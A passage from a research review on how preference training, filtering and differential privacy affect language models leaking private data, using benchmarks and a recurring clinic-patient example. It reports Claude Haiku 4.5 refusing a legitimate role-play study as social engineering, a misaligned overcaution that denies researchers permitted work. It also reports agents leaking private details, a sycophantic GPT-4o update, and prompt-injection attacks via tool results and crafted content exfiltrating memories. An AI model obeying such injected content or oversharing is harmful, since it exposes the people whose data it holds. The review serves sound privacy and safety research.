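The experiment with email addresses is limited to one archive and one type of data. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have seen these addresses many times. A patient's number that appeared once in a transcript could be much harder to recall. The researchers also report the checkpoint with the highest recall, which makes the effect look larger, especially for Qwen3-8B, where recall rose from one address to ten. They note that the absolute increase was larger in larger models, but the three models also differ in design and training data, so size may not explain the difference.

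They also didn't train the models on the same questions with SFT, or reward them for a task that needs little recall, such as arithmetic. We therefore can't tell whether the cause was reinforcement learning or practice at answering obscure questions. The new training used no human ratings.

### Detecting which comparisons went into training

A model can retain a trace of private text without being able to reproduce it. Membership inference tests for such traces by estimating whether a known piece of text was in the training data. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

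Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, compared DPO and PPO in this way. For a comparison with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, they calculated

$$\Delta\rho = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If training tripled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A high score suggests that the model was trained on this comparison. Calculating the score requires access to the model from before preference training, or a similar one.

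They used two datasets. One contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, where the preferred answer is the one with more votes from users. The other contains film-review text from IMDB, where the preferred text is the one with positive sentiment. The AUROC scores for whole comparisons included:

| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
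|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 0.907 | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

On Stack Exchange, DPO left an obvious trace, while PPO left almost none. PPO hadn't learned less, since the reward-model score of Mistral-7B's answers rose from −1.95 after SFT to −0.77 with PPO, compared with −1.04 with DPO.

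On IMDB, the larger models were close to chance even with DPO. Feng and colleagues attribute this to how easy the task was. Mistral-7B identified the preferred text more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data, so learning individual examples would have helped it little. A clinic's preference data would probably be more like Stack Exchange, with specific questions and detailed answers.

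They also explain the gap theoretically by noting that DPO trains directly on the stored answers and so can overfit to them. Their formal comparison omits the KL penalty and assumes that both algorithms reach their optimum, so it explains the direction of the gap but not its size.

The score also favours PPO, because DPO's loss widens almost exactly the gap that $\Delta\rho$ measures, so we would expect DPO to leave a trace there. A score near 0.5 for PPO shows that this method can't find the comparisons in the chatbot. They might still be easy to find in the reward model, which did train on them, so a company that released both models would need to test each one.

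Comparisons of chatbot answers by people hired or invited to rate them can also be detected after DPO training. Yang, Liu and Li (2026, *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*) trained Gemma 2 2B for only 100 steps on comparisons from hh-rlhf. A version of the same attack achieved an average AUROC of 0.804 over three runs. The training comparisons were whichever ones the program drew from a pool of 1,000, and the comparisons not used in training came from the rest of that pool, so a difference in topic or style is unlikely to explain the result. However, the test sets were small, with no more than 100 training comparisons in each run.

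Reinforcement learning can leave traces that this kind of attack misses. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests for changes in behaviour instead of stored answers, measuring how much more often a model solves each question after RLVR and how far its answers have changed. This method identified training questions with an AUROC of around 0.8, although it worked less well on questions that the model could already solve. Standard ways of restraining training did little to hide the trace. Dai and colleagues likewise found that RLVR can change a model's behaviour on training questions without making them easier to detect from probabilities, so a low score on one test doesn't prove that a model has retained nothing.

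Detection, though, harms privacy much less than regurgitation does. Someone must already have Keller's transcript to use the method on it. They might then show that a company trained on it without permission, but they wouldn't learn her number from the model.

### Have human ratings caused any of this?

No study has shown that they have. The experiments show that after reinforcement learning, a model can still recite text it memorised in fine-tuning, and can occasionally recite its reinforcement learning prompts. A model can also memorise text from preference pairs when it trains on them directly, and rewarding it for recalling facts can bring out personal data from pre-training. Memorisation was closest to zero in the route that depends most on ratings, where private text would have to pass through a reward model's scores.

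Some of the DPO tests did use human preferences, but they measured detection. Even if a model recited a phone number, that wouldn't prove the ratings were responsible, because the model could have learned the number by training on the text, as in SFT. To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers could train copies of a model on the same pairs with real, reversed and random choices, then compare how much private text each copy recites. If the copies recited equal amounts, the cause would be the text and not the preferences.

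The email experiment suggests a less direct way that human ratings might affect leakage. Sharma and colleagues found that raters favour truthful answers in ordinary preference data. Some of those answers depend on obscure facts. If a checker that rewards such facts can make a model better at recalling email addresses, a reward model trained on human choices might do the same. The effect could be much weaker, because raters often can't tell whether an obscure fact is right and also reward many other things. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model in place of the checker would test this.

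## Observations of released models that hold private information

Released models now keep a secret well when they are told to and a user then asks for it. They do much worse when nobody has marked a detail as private and they have to judge whether the recipient should see it. In the newest large test of that judgement, even the agent that leaked least revealed something in about a third of tasks, though the researchers had picked tasks likely to cause leaks.

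Tests of whether models reveal private information in the wrong setting go back to *ConfAIde* (2023) and *PrivacyLens* (2024). Newer benchmarks give models far more private data and more tasks that use it.

### Private details in memories and office files

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, tested how models use saved memories. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each, such as income, health and relationships. They put all of a person's details in the prompt, in the format ChatGPT uses for memories, and asked the model to write a message on that person's behalf, for instance to a bank's loan officer. Each person had about 45 such tasks.

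GPT-5 labelled each detail as necessary or inappropriate for each task, judging from the viewpoints of people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. The researchers scored only the details that received the same label from all three viewpoints. DeepSeek-R1 checked which details appeared in the messages.

The main score is a worst-case measure of the share of a person's details that appeared at least once where they didn't belong, across all tasks and five answers per task. It ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B.

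These figures count a detail as leaked if it appears in any of many messages, so they don't give the chance of a leak in one message. A detail with a 0.13% chance of appearing in any one message has about a 25% chance of appearing somewhere in 225 messages, which is five answers to each of 45 tasks. GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% with five answers to each. Small chances also add up within a message. If the memory holds a hundred inappropriate details and each has an independent 0.13% chance of appearing, about one message in eight leaks something.

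*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on simulated office tasks. In each of 125 cases, an employee asks an agent to send information to a manager, a colleague or someone outside the company. The agent searches simulated emails, chats and meeting notes, which usually contain four items that the recipient needs and four that they shouldn't see. GPT-5.2 judged which items reached the final message. It agreed with human labels 83–91% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

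DeepSeek-R1 leaked at least one sensitive item in 15.8% of cases and Grok-3 in 50.9%, with the other seven models in between. Agents leaked more when writing to senior staff than to junior staff, and generally less to outsiders.

Three OpenAI models took both tests:

| Model | CIMemories: private details leaked at least once | CIMemories: needed details shared | CI-Work: cases with a leak | CI-Work: needed items shared |
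|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 43.9% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% | 32.2% | 92.8% |

GPT-4o leaked least in both tests, but it also shared the least of what the recipient needed. In CI-Work, it leaked in about eight fewer cases than GPT-5, a difference that could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between leaking and passing on what the recipient needed. DeepSeek-R1, which had the lowest leak rate, shared only 53.1% of the needed items, so its low leak rate came partly from sharing less overall.

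We would expect this pattern if training for helpfulness also taught models to overshare, but also if some models just write fuller messages, whatever the reason.

### Agents released in 2026

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update to send to the hiring manager about a job candidate. While gathering material, GPT-6 Astra came across a sensitive background-check record and included it in the update.

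No task required the protected details, and the instructions never asked for them. But the agents also had no list of what to withhold. A task counted as a leak if GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, found that at least one protected detail had reached someone who shouldn't have it. The researchers ran 12 combinations of a model and an agent framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. Seven of them show the range:

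| Model | Framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 95.5% | 88.1% | 95.7% |
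| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

We should expect much lower rates in everyday use. Guo and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions in ways that tend to encourage oversharing, such as asking for a self-contained briefing. They then kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had already leaked. This selection may also be unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which comes from the same company as Sol and so is more likely than Claude or Gemini to share its weaknesses.

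Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 completed nearly the same share of tasks, but Grok leaked more than twice as often, which weakens the idea that a useful agent has to leak. Completion is a cruder measure than the share of needed details that an agent passes on, so the trade-off in CI-Work may still be real, but it doesn't require leak rates near 90%.

The leak rate also depended heavily on the type of information. On average, agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, compared with 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They were better at protecting information that looks secret in almost any setting. Such an agent at the clinic might withhold Ruth Keller's card number from her employer but mention that she has an appointment on Tuesday.

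### Longer conversations and stored memories

Most of these tests score a single message or task. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned CIMemories into conversations between two agents, each with its own user's memories, and ran them on open Qwen and Llama models. Leakage rose by as much as threefold when the conversations went from one turn to six, but the rates per conversation were still low. Over six turns, Llama 3.1 8B revealed an average of 0.8% of the details it should have withheld and shared only 24.5% of the needed details. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B revealed 2.2% and shared only 33.0%.

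*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited five finished products in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers chatted with each one as two invented people, then asked questions to find out what it had retained. The memories the products showed to users contained about 20% less than the products had stored. All five could still produce some details after the researchers used the deletion controls.

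Giving a detail back to the account's owner isn't itself a leak, but it means that a model can still have access to private data the user thinks is gone, and a later task might expose that data. In a separate demonstration with specially crafted content, Gemini disclosed stored details to an outside email recipient at a rate of 31.9%. This attack on one product shows that such a leak is possible, but not how often one happens by accident.

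### A real need and the wrong recipient

Ebead and colleagues tested whether a genuine need for information makes a model more likely to give it to the wrong person. They used situations like one in which a billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund for an online course, but a fellow student asks for them instead.

One model played both people in each conversation, one holding the information and the other trying to get it. The researchers varied whether the situation called for the information and whether the person asking had a right to it. Each model had 27 conversations of each type, and shared the information in this many:

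| Model | No need, no relevant role | No need, relevant role elsewhere | Real need, wrong person | Real need, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |

All four models gave the information to every rightful recipient. They also gave it to the wrong person in 44–67% of the conversations where the need was real. In the clinic example, the wrong person would be a caller who correctly says the reminder service needs Keller's number and offers to pass it on.

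The comparison between columns is less reliable than it looks from the totals, because each type has only nine scenarios, with three conversations each, and the scenarios differ in more than the need and the recipient. The models were also playing people who decide what to do with their own data, and an assistant that guards someone else's data under instructions might behave differently.

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all. Its responses described the set-up as a social engineering attack, even when a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to arrange a stipend. Refusing prevents leaks, but it doesn't show that the model can identify who is entitled to the information.

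### Secrets that a model has instructions to keep

Later training has probably made models better at keeping secrets when told to. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 on *DecodingTrust* and the refusals that Fairoze and colleagues encountered both support this.

Results from password tests are consistent with this. One such test, Gandalf, is named after an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 and 0.99 out of 1 on two versions of this test, and 1.00 and 0.99 after further training on conflicting instructions. The model was already so close to the maximum that the further training can explain little of its final performance.

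For 2026 models, the closest published figures cover broader behaviour than keeping secrets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a score of 99.99% on tests in which a user tries to override instructions from the system or developer, of which an instruction to keep a secret is only one example. In workplace tests that OpenAI designed to provoke mistakes, GPT-6 Astra sent data somewhere it shouldn't have 4.3% of the time, down from 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With OpenAI's rules for deployed agents about when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 4.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 8.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

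Models have also become better at resisting instructions hidden in tool results, which attackers can use to steal data. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance on its harder test of such attacks rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI ran most of these tests itself, and it uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train GPT-6 Astra and to evaluate it. A model may do better against attacks that resemble its training than against unfamiliar ones. An outside company, Gray Swan, tested the models with its own hidden instructions, which aimed at data theft and other harmful actions. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is probably real, but the model is less secure than its near-perfect scores suggest.

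GPT-6 Astra had low error rates in OpenAI's tests but a 37–45% leak rate in AgentCIScope. These results are compatible because Guo and colleagues chose tasks that had already caused leaks and counted any protected detail that reached the wrong person. Their agents also had to recognise private details without a rule naming them. Specific rules probably help most, since Mireshghallah and colleagues found that general privacy reminders led models to share everything or nothing. No one has yet run the same tasks on 2026 models with and without a list of what to withhold, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from the missing rule.

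### Why a leak rate doesn't identify its cause

None of these results shows that human ratings made the models leak, because a released model's leak rate reflects every stage of its training. The developers of Apertus published a checkpoint after each stage, but makers of leading commercial models rarely do.

Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. GPT-5 leaked more than GPT-4o in both CIMemories and CI-Work, but the two models differ in far more than how OpenAI used raters. For the same reason, GPT-6 Astra's better results don't show that preference training is harmless. Safety training could have outweighed a push towards disclosure from preference training, or there may have been no such push.

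Some of the variation doesn't come from training. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of AgentCIScope tasks in one framework and 43.6% in another. Ebead and colleagues produced a much larger change by editing a character's memories. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played someone with a trusting past, it shared private information in 24 of the 27 conversations where the asker had a relevant role elsewhere but no present need to know, compared with two without those memories. A sceptical past had little effect on these conversations, but it made the character withhold information from the rightful recipient in five of 27.

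A business can also change a model's behaviour after release by fine-tuning it. *Privacy Collapse (2026)* reports that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness can become worse at distinguishing necessary memories from inappropriate ones. It might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. If a clinic's customised assistant leaked in this way, the original developer's raters might not have contributed to the leak.

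Developers can trace a change in a model's behaviour more closely than outsiders can, and OpenAI published a rare example in 2025. That April, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

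This is reasonable evidence that user ratings can help push a widely used model in a direction its developer doesn't want. But the case concerned flattery, not secrets, and OpenAI blamed a combination of changes without measuring the effect of the ratings alone. Users also rated single answers rather than comparing them. In its later system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported significant advances in minimising sycophancy, so a model's current behaviour can hide the effects of earlier training.

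## Trials of filtering and differential privacy

Developers can try to keep preference training from causing leaks by filtering private text out of the data before training, or by using differential privacy, which keeps the text but limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Both reduce the risk of regurgitation, but their effect on in-context disclosure is much less certain. Filtering may even remove examples from which a model could learn to keep a secret.

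### Where a filter can act

Filtering can start with the prompts, before the model has answered any of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this for InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. Most of their prompts came from customers trying earlier versions on OpenAI's website. The researchers removed training prompts that contained PII so that the models wouldn't learn customers' details. The resulting datasets had about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO, including some that the raters had written.

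A filter like this would keep Ruth Keller's record from both the raters and the model. But raters would then never choose between an answer that gives out her number and one that offers to take a message.

A developer can also filter finished comparisons just before training the reward model or running DPO. By then the raters have already seen any secrets in them, but the filter can check the prompt and both answers together.

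Developers could also drop whole comparisons that an influence score marks as harmful, whether or not they contain PII. Li and colleagues suggested this without trying it, and judging by their scores, a developer would have to drop a lot of data. For DPO on the largest Pythia model, the average contribution score was 0.124, and no single comparison can score above 1. Dropping the worst 1% of comparisons would therefore lower the average by at most about 0.01, or 8%. The dropped comparisons might also have taught the model useful skills, such as answering questions from its prompt.

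OpenAI's recent public statements about filtering are fairly general. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI (2025) described Privacy Filter, a tool it built to "detect and mask" personal information in training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the company may train on ChatGPT and Codex interactions and that it filters them to reduce personal information. The summary gives no method or error rate and doesn't distinguish preference data from other training data.

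### How much do detectors miss?

OpenAI released an open-weight version of Privacy Filter in April 2026, which gives some idea of the error rates, though the version OpenAI runs on its own training data may be different. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports that the filter found 98% of the personal-data tokens in a large synthetic benchmark. It did worse on phone numbers in short test sentences, finding 92% when a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after, and 32% when there was no clue.

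Other tests also had mixed results. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested three detectors on 560 texts with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. One of the detectors was Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that combines fixed patterns with a language-processing model. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages and reported separate results for highly sensitive details such as religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) introduced a small specialised detector and tested it on medical and legal text.

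| Detector | What it had to find | Share found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Phone numbers in messy text | 76% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Names in messy text | 78% | Zafar and Nowaczyk |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive details | 7% | Vats and colleagues |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Highly sensitive details | 57% | Vats and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | Highly sensitive details | 74% | Vats and colleagues |
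| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive details | 77% | Vats and colleagues |
| GLiNER2-PII | Personal data in medical text | 68% | *GLiNER2-PII* |

These figures don't directly measure how much private text a filter would leave behind. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a detail as found if the detector marked any part of it, so a half-masked phone number could count as a success. Vats and colleagues required the detector to assign the right category, so one that masked someone's religion but labelled it as a name would get no credit.

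The type of text also matters a lot. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) reports that Presidio caught all the PII in a sample résumé-processing workflow, while fixed patterns alone caught 88.9%. A developer would need to measure a filter's miss rate on its own preference data. Fine-tuning the detector on similar text can help. On synthetic medical and legal questions, OpenAI raised its filter's recall from 80% to 96% by training it on a tenth of the dataset's training examples.

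### The clinic prompt with the number removed

In the clinic example, a rater who sees the original prompt can compare an answer that gives Keller's number with one that takes a message.

If a filter deletes the number before the model answers, the model can't copy it. It might offer to take a message, reply that it doesn't have the number, or invent one. Raters would probably reject the invented number, which would train the model not to make numbers up. But none of these answers reveals a secret from the prompt, so comparing them can't train the reward model to penalize leaks. The model may learn to answer "I don't have her number" because this is true in training. At the real clinic, the number is in the prompt, and the model hasn't been trained to withhold it.

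If the filter replaces the number with a placeholder such as [PHONE], raters can still choose between an answer that says "Her number is [PHONE]" and one that takes a message. Their choice teaches the model either to copy a detail that the prompt marks as confidential or to withhold it. Because the model was trained on a placeholder, what it learns might not carry over to real digits. *Redacting Personal Data* leaves the effect of placeholders on a model's output to future work.

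If the prompt lists three patients and each phone number becomes [PHONE], there is also no way to tell whether an answer gives Keller's number or someone else's. Numbering the placeholders would fix this. A developer could also replace each number with a realistic made-up one, using the same substitute in the prompt and both answers. The model would still train on digits, and memorising the made-up number would do no harm as long as it didn't belong to a real person.

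| Version of the prompt | What the model can copy | Can the comparison teach it to withhold? | Can it memorise the real number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The real number | Yes | Yes |
| Number deleted | Nothing | No | No |
| Placeholder | The placeholder | Yes, if the lesson carries over to digits | No |
| Made-up number | The made-up number | Yes | No |

The last column assumes that the filter catches every copy of the number, but a filter that runs on finished comparisons can easily miss one. Suppose a nurse asks for Keller's number and the chosen answer is just "555-0142". The prompt says "phone number" before the digits, but nothing in the answer identifies them as a phone number. If the developer filters each text separately and the filter's errors are independent, OpenAI's figures give a 63% chance that it masks the number in the prompt and misses it in the answer. DPO would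 then train the model to produce Keller's real number from a prompt that no longer contains it, which creates the most pressure to memorise the number. Once the filter finds one copy in a comparison, it should replace them all.

Deleting numbers also leaves fewer comparisons for learning raters' preferences about secrets. If a filter removes the number from 92% of 1,000 such comparisons, only 80 remain useful. The standard error of the estimated reward gap becomes about 3.5 times as large, and training magnifies any error in that gap.

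Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, print a comparison from hh-rlhf that shows what a filter could throw away. A user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive. The rejected answer gives a number, and the chosen one says that the information isn't available. A filter that dropped every comparison containing a phone number would delete this one, even though the rater had chosen the discreet answer. (The prompt doesn't contain the number, so the lesson is about supplying one from memory or making one up.)

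### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy could keep such comparisons in the data while limiting what the model retains from each. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible outcomes $S$,

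$$P(M(D_1) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D_2) \in S) + \delta$$

The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome. The limit is a factor of 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, 55 at $\varepsilon = 4$, and about 3,000 at $\varepsilon = 8$. The parameter $\delta$ is a small extra allowance, which developers often set near one divided by the number of records.

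If only one of the 100,000 call transcripts in a dataset contains Keller's ten-digit number, a model trained without that transcript has a one in ten billion chance of guessing the number. With $\varepsilon$ at 4 and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, a model trained with the transcript can have at most about a one in 100,000 chance of producing the number on a given attempt, and nearly all of that limit comes from $\delta$.

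The guarantee weakens quickly if the number appears in several records. If 20 transcripts contain it and $\varepsilon$ is 1 for each, the permitted factor rises from 2.7 to about 485 million. Keller would need a guarantee that covers all her records together.

The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of gradient descent. At each step, it computes a separate gradient for each record and shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit. It then averages the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The model can still learn patterns that many records share, but the noise tends to obscure a detail found in only one. If hundreds of comparisons favour withholding a phone number, the model could therefore learn to do so without learning any of the numbers.

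### Making all three stages private

Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, applied differential privacy to the whole sequence of SFT, reward model training and PPO. They split the data into three separate parts.

1. They ran SFT on the first part with DP-SGD.
2. They trained the reward model on the second part, again with DP-SGD.
3. They ran a modified PPO on the third part, which contained only prompts. Standard PPO often makes several passes over each batch, but they made only one, which simplified the privacy accounting.

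Each person's data could go into only one of the three parts, so the finished model had the same $\varepsilon$ as each stage rather than the sum across the stages.

The reward model needs protection even though nobody outside the company needs to see it. Its scores affect every update in the third stage, so those updates depend on all the comparisons in the second part. The standard privacy calculation for DP-SGD doesn't account for this dependence, so it holds only if the reward model is already private.

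Wu and colleagues tested small GPT-2 models on two tasks. For positive film reviews, an existing sentiment classifier gave the reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained the reward model on human ratings that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The average reward scores were as follows (they aren't comparable between the two tasks):

| Task and model | $\varepsilon$ = 1 | $\varepsilon$ = 2 | $\varepsilon$ = 4 | $\varepsilon$ = 8 | No privacy |
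|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large | 0.71 | 1.91 | 3.20 | 3.38 | 3.32 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Medium | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| Summaries, GPT-2 Large | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Differential privacy reduced performance only slightly on film reviews once $\varepsilon$ reached 4, but much more on the summarization task with human ratings. With $\varepsilon$ at 1, all three summarization models scored lower after PPO than after SFT. With $\varepsilon$ at 4, PPO raised GPT-2 Large's score by 0.54, compared with 0.95 without privacy. The two smaller models gained only about a fifth and a quarter of what they gained without privacy.

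I wouldn't read much into the differences between neighbouring privacy budgets. GPT-2 Large did best on summaries at $\varepsilon$ = 2 and got worse as the protection loosened, and Wu and colleagues think better tuning might explain this. They also expect privacy to reduce performance less in larger models. The experiment shows that private preference training is possible, but their largest model was tiny by current standards, so the results are little guide to how much performance would be lost now.

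### Protecting a person's choices

Preference data can contain many comparisons from the same person, so protecting each comparison separately may not be enough. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) introduces AUP-RLHF, a method that protects all of a person's comparisons together.

A simpler method is to flip some of the choices at random before training. Protecting a person who makes $m$ choices with a total budget of $\varepsilon$ leaves a budget of only $\varepsilon/m$ for each choice. With 50 choices and $\varepsilon = 8$, each recorded choice would match the person's true choice just 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

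AUP-RLHF instead averages the gradients from each person's choices. It checks that most people's averages lie close together and stops training if they are too scattered. Otherwise, it removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. The method can use less noise because averages over many choices vary less from person to person.

In the summary experiment, 1,800 users contributed 50 comparisons each. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and preferred those of the privately trained Gemma-2-2B model to those of the SFT model 39% of the time with $\varepsilon$ at 3 and 63% with $\varepsilon$ at 8. Preference training therefore made the summaries worse at the stricter setting. It improved them at the looser one, but that setting allows the protected data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 3,000.

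AUP-RLHF also protects only the raters' choices. Zhang and colleagues treat the prompts and answers as public, which is reasonable if they come from a published dataset. If a comparison contains Keller's record, the method hides which answer the rater preferred but does not protect the phone number in the record.

### Making only the reward model private

Cho and Sun protect the whole comparison, including the prompt and both answers, but apply differential privacy only when training the reward model. They have a public chatbot write several answers to each prompt and use the private reward model to pick the best one. This step doesn't access the preference data again, so it uses no more of the privacy budget.

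Cho and Sun keep a pre-trained network fixed and train only a final linear layer to produce the reward. If the network's output vectors have bounded norm, so do the gradients, and DP-SGD rarely needs to shrink them. This is an advantage over DPO and PPO, where the gradient of an answer's log probability can be arbitrarily large, so DP-SGD may have to shrink many gradients and distort what the model learns.

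They also bound how far the result falls short of the best model under the KL-penalised objective. For $n$ comparisons and a reward layer with $d$ inputs, the shortfall is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d}{\beta n} + \frac{d}{\beta n^2 \varepsilon^2}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is there even without privacy. The second is the cost of privacy, which shrinks faster as data accumulates. With 32,000 comparisons and $\varepsilon$ at 0.5, it is 8,000 times smaller than the first, though the omitted constants could change that a lot. The bound also applies to the exact optimum and not to picking the best of several answers.

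They tested the method on human comparisons from hh-rlhf. After training on 32,000 pairs, the private reward model identified the rater's choice in 58.9% of held-out pairs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. A private version of DPO reached about 52%, and a version that made the training of both the reward model and the chatbot private reached about 53%.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method. Cho and Sun tested their method with the reward model's scores, but tested the other two by checking which answer the trained chatbot made more probable. A reward model is trained directly for this test, while a chatbot can learn to write better answers without improving much on it. The accuracy is also low in absolute terms. Li and colleagues' reward model, trained without differential privacy, reached 69% on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though it was a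 different model. The fixed network probably limits accuracy more than the noise does, since quadrupling $\varepsilon$ added less than a percentage point.

The question about the chief executive's phone number also shows a limit of using a reward model to pick among a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot wrote two or four candidates, the reward model picked an invented phone number. With eight or more, it picked a refusal. This is a single example, but a reward model can pick a discreet answer only if the chatbot has written one.

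### Why a private model can still read out a secret

The definition of differential privacy compares models trained with and without a given record. A number in the current prompt is an input to the finished model, not part of its training data, so the definition places no limit on what the model does with it.

An extreme example is a program, written without any training data, that repeats the last phone number in its prompt. Changing a training record can't affect this program, so it satisfies differential privacy with both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at zero, but it would still give Keller's number to every caller.

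Differential privacy can also preserve a preference for disclosure. If raters choose the answer that discloses a secret in 60% of many thousands of pairs, removing one pair hardly changes the result, and the added noise may leave that preference intact. With a strict privacy budget, the noise might weaken the preference, but it would also weaken other things the model learned from raters.

The detector studies tested how well detectors find PII but didn't train a chatbot on the filtered text. The three differential privacy studies reported rewards, win rates and accuracy at predicting choices. None of these studies measured in-context disclosure before and after filtering preference data. To test the effect of filtering directly, researchers would train copies of one model on the same human comparisons, leaving the private details in for one copy and deleting them, replacing them with placeholders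 or replacing them with made-up details for the others. They would then give each copy new prompts containing realistic secrets, with requests from both the anonymous caller and the nurse.

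## Trials of rewards that penalise disclosure

A developer can also leave private details in the training prompts and change the reward so that answers lose points for revealing them to the wrong person. This approach has reduced leaks in most of the models researchers have tried it on, but the trained models often leave out more of what the recipient needs. In most of these trials, the reward came from a rule or an LLM judge. PrivacyAlign instead used people's judgements about leaks, and showed that training on them can reduce leaks.

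### How a large penalty teaches a model to withhold

The general form of the reward is

$$R = T - \lambda D$$

where $T$ is 1 if the rightful recipient gets what they need, $D$ is 1 if the answer reveals something improperly, and both are otherwise 0. The size of the penalty is $\lambda$.

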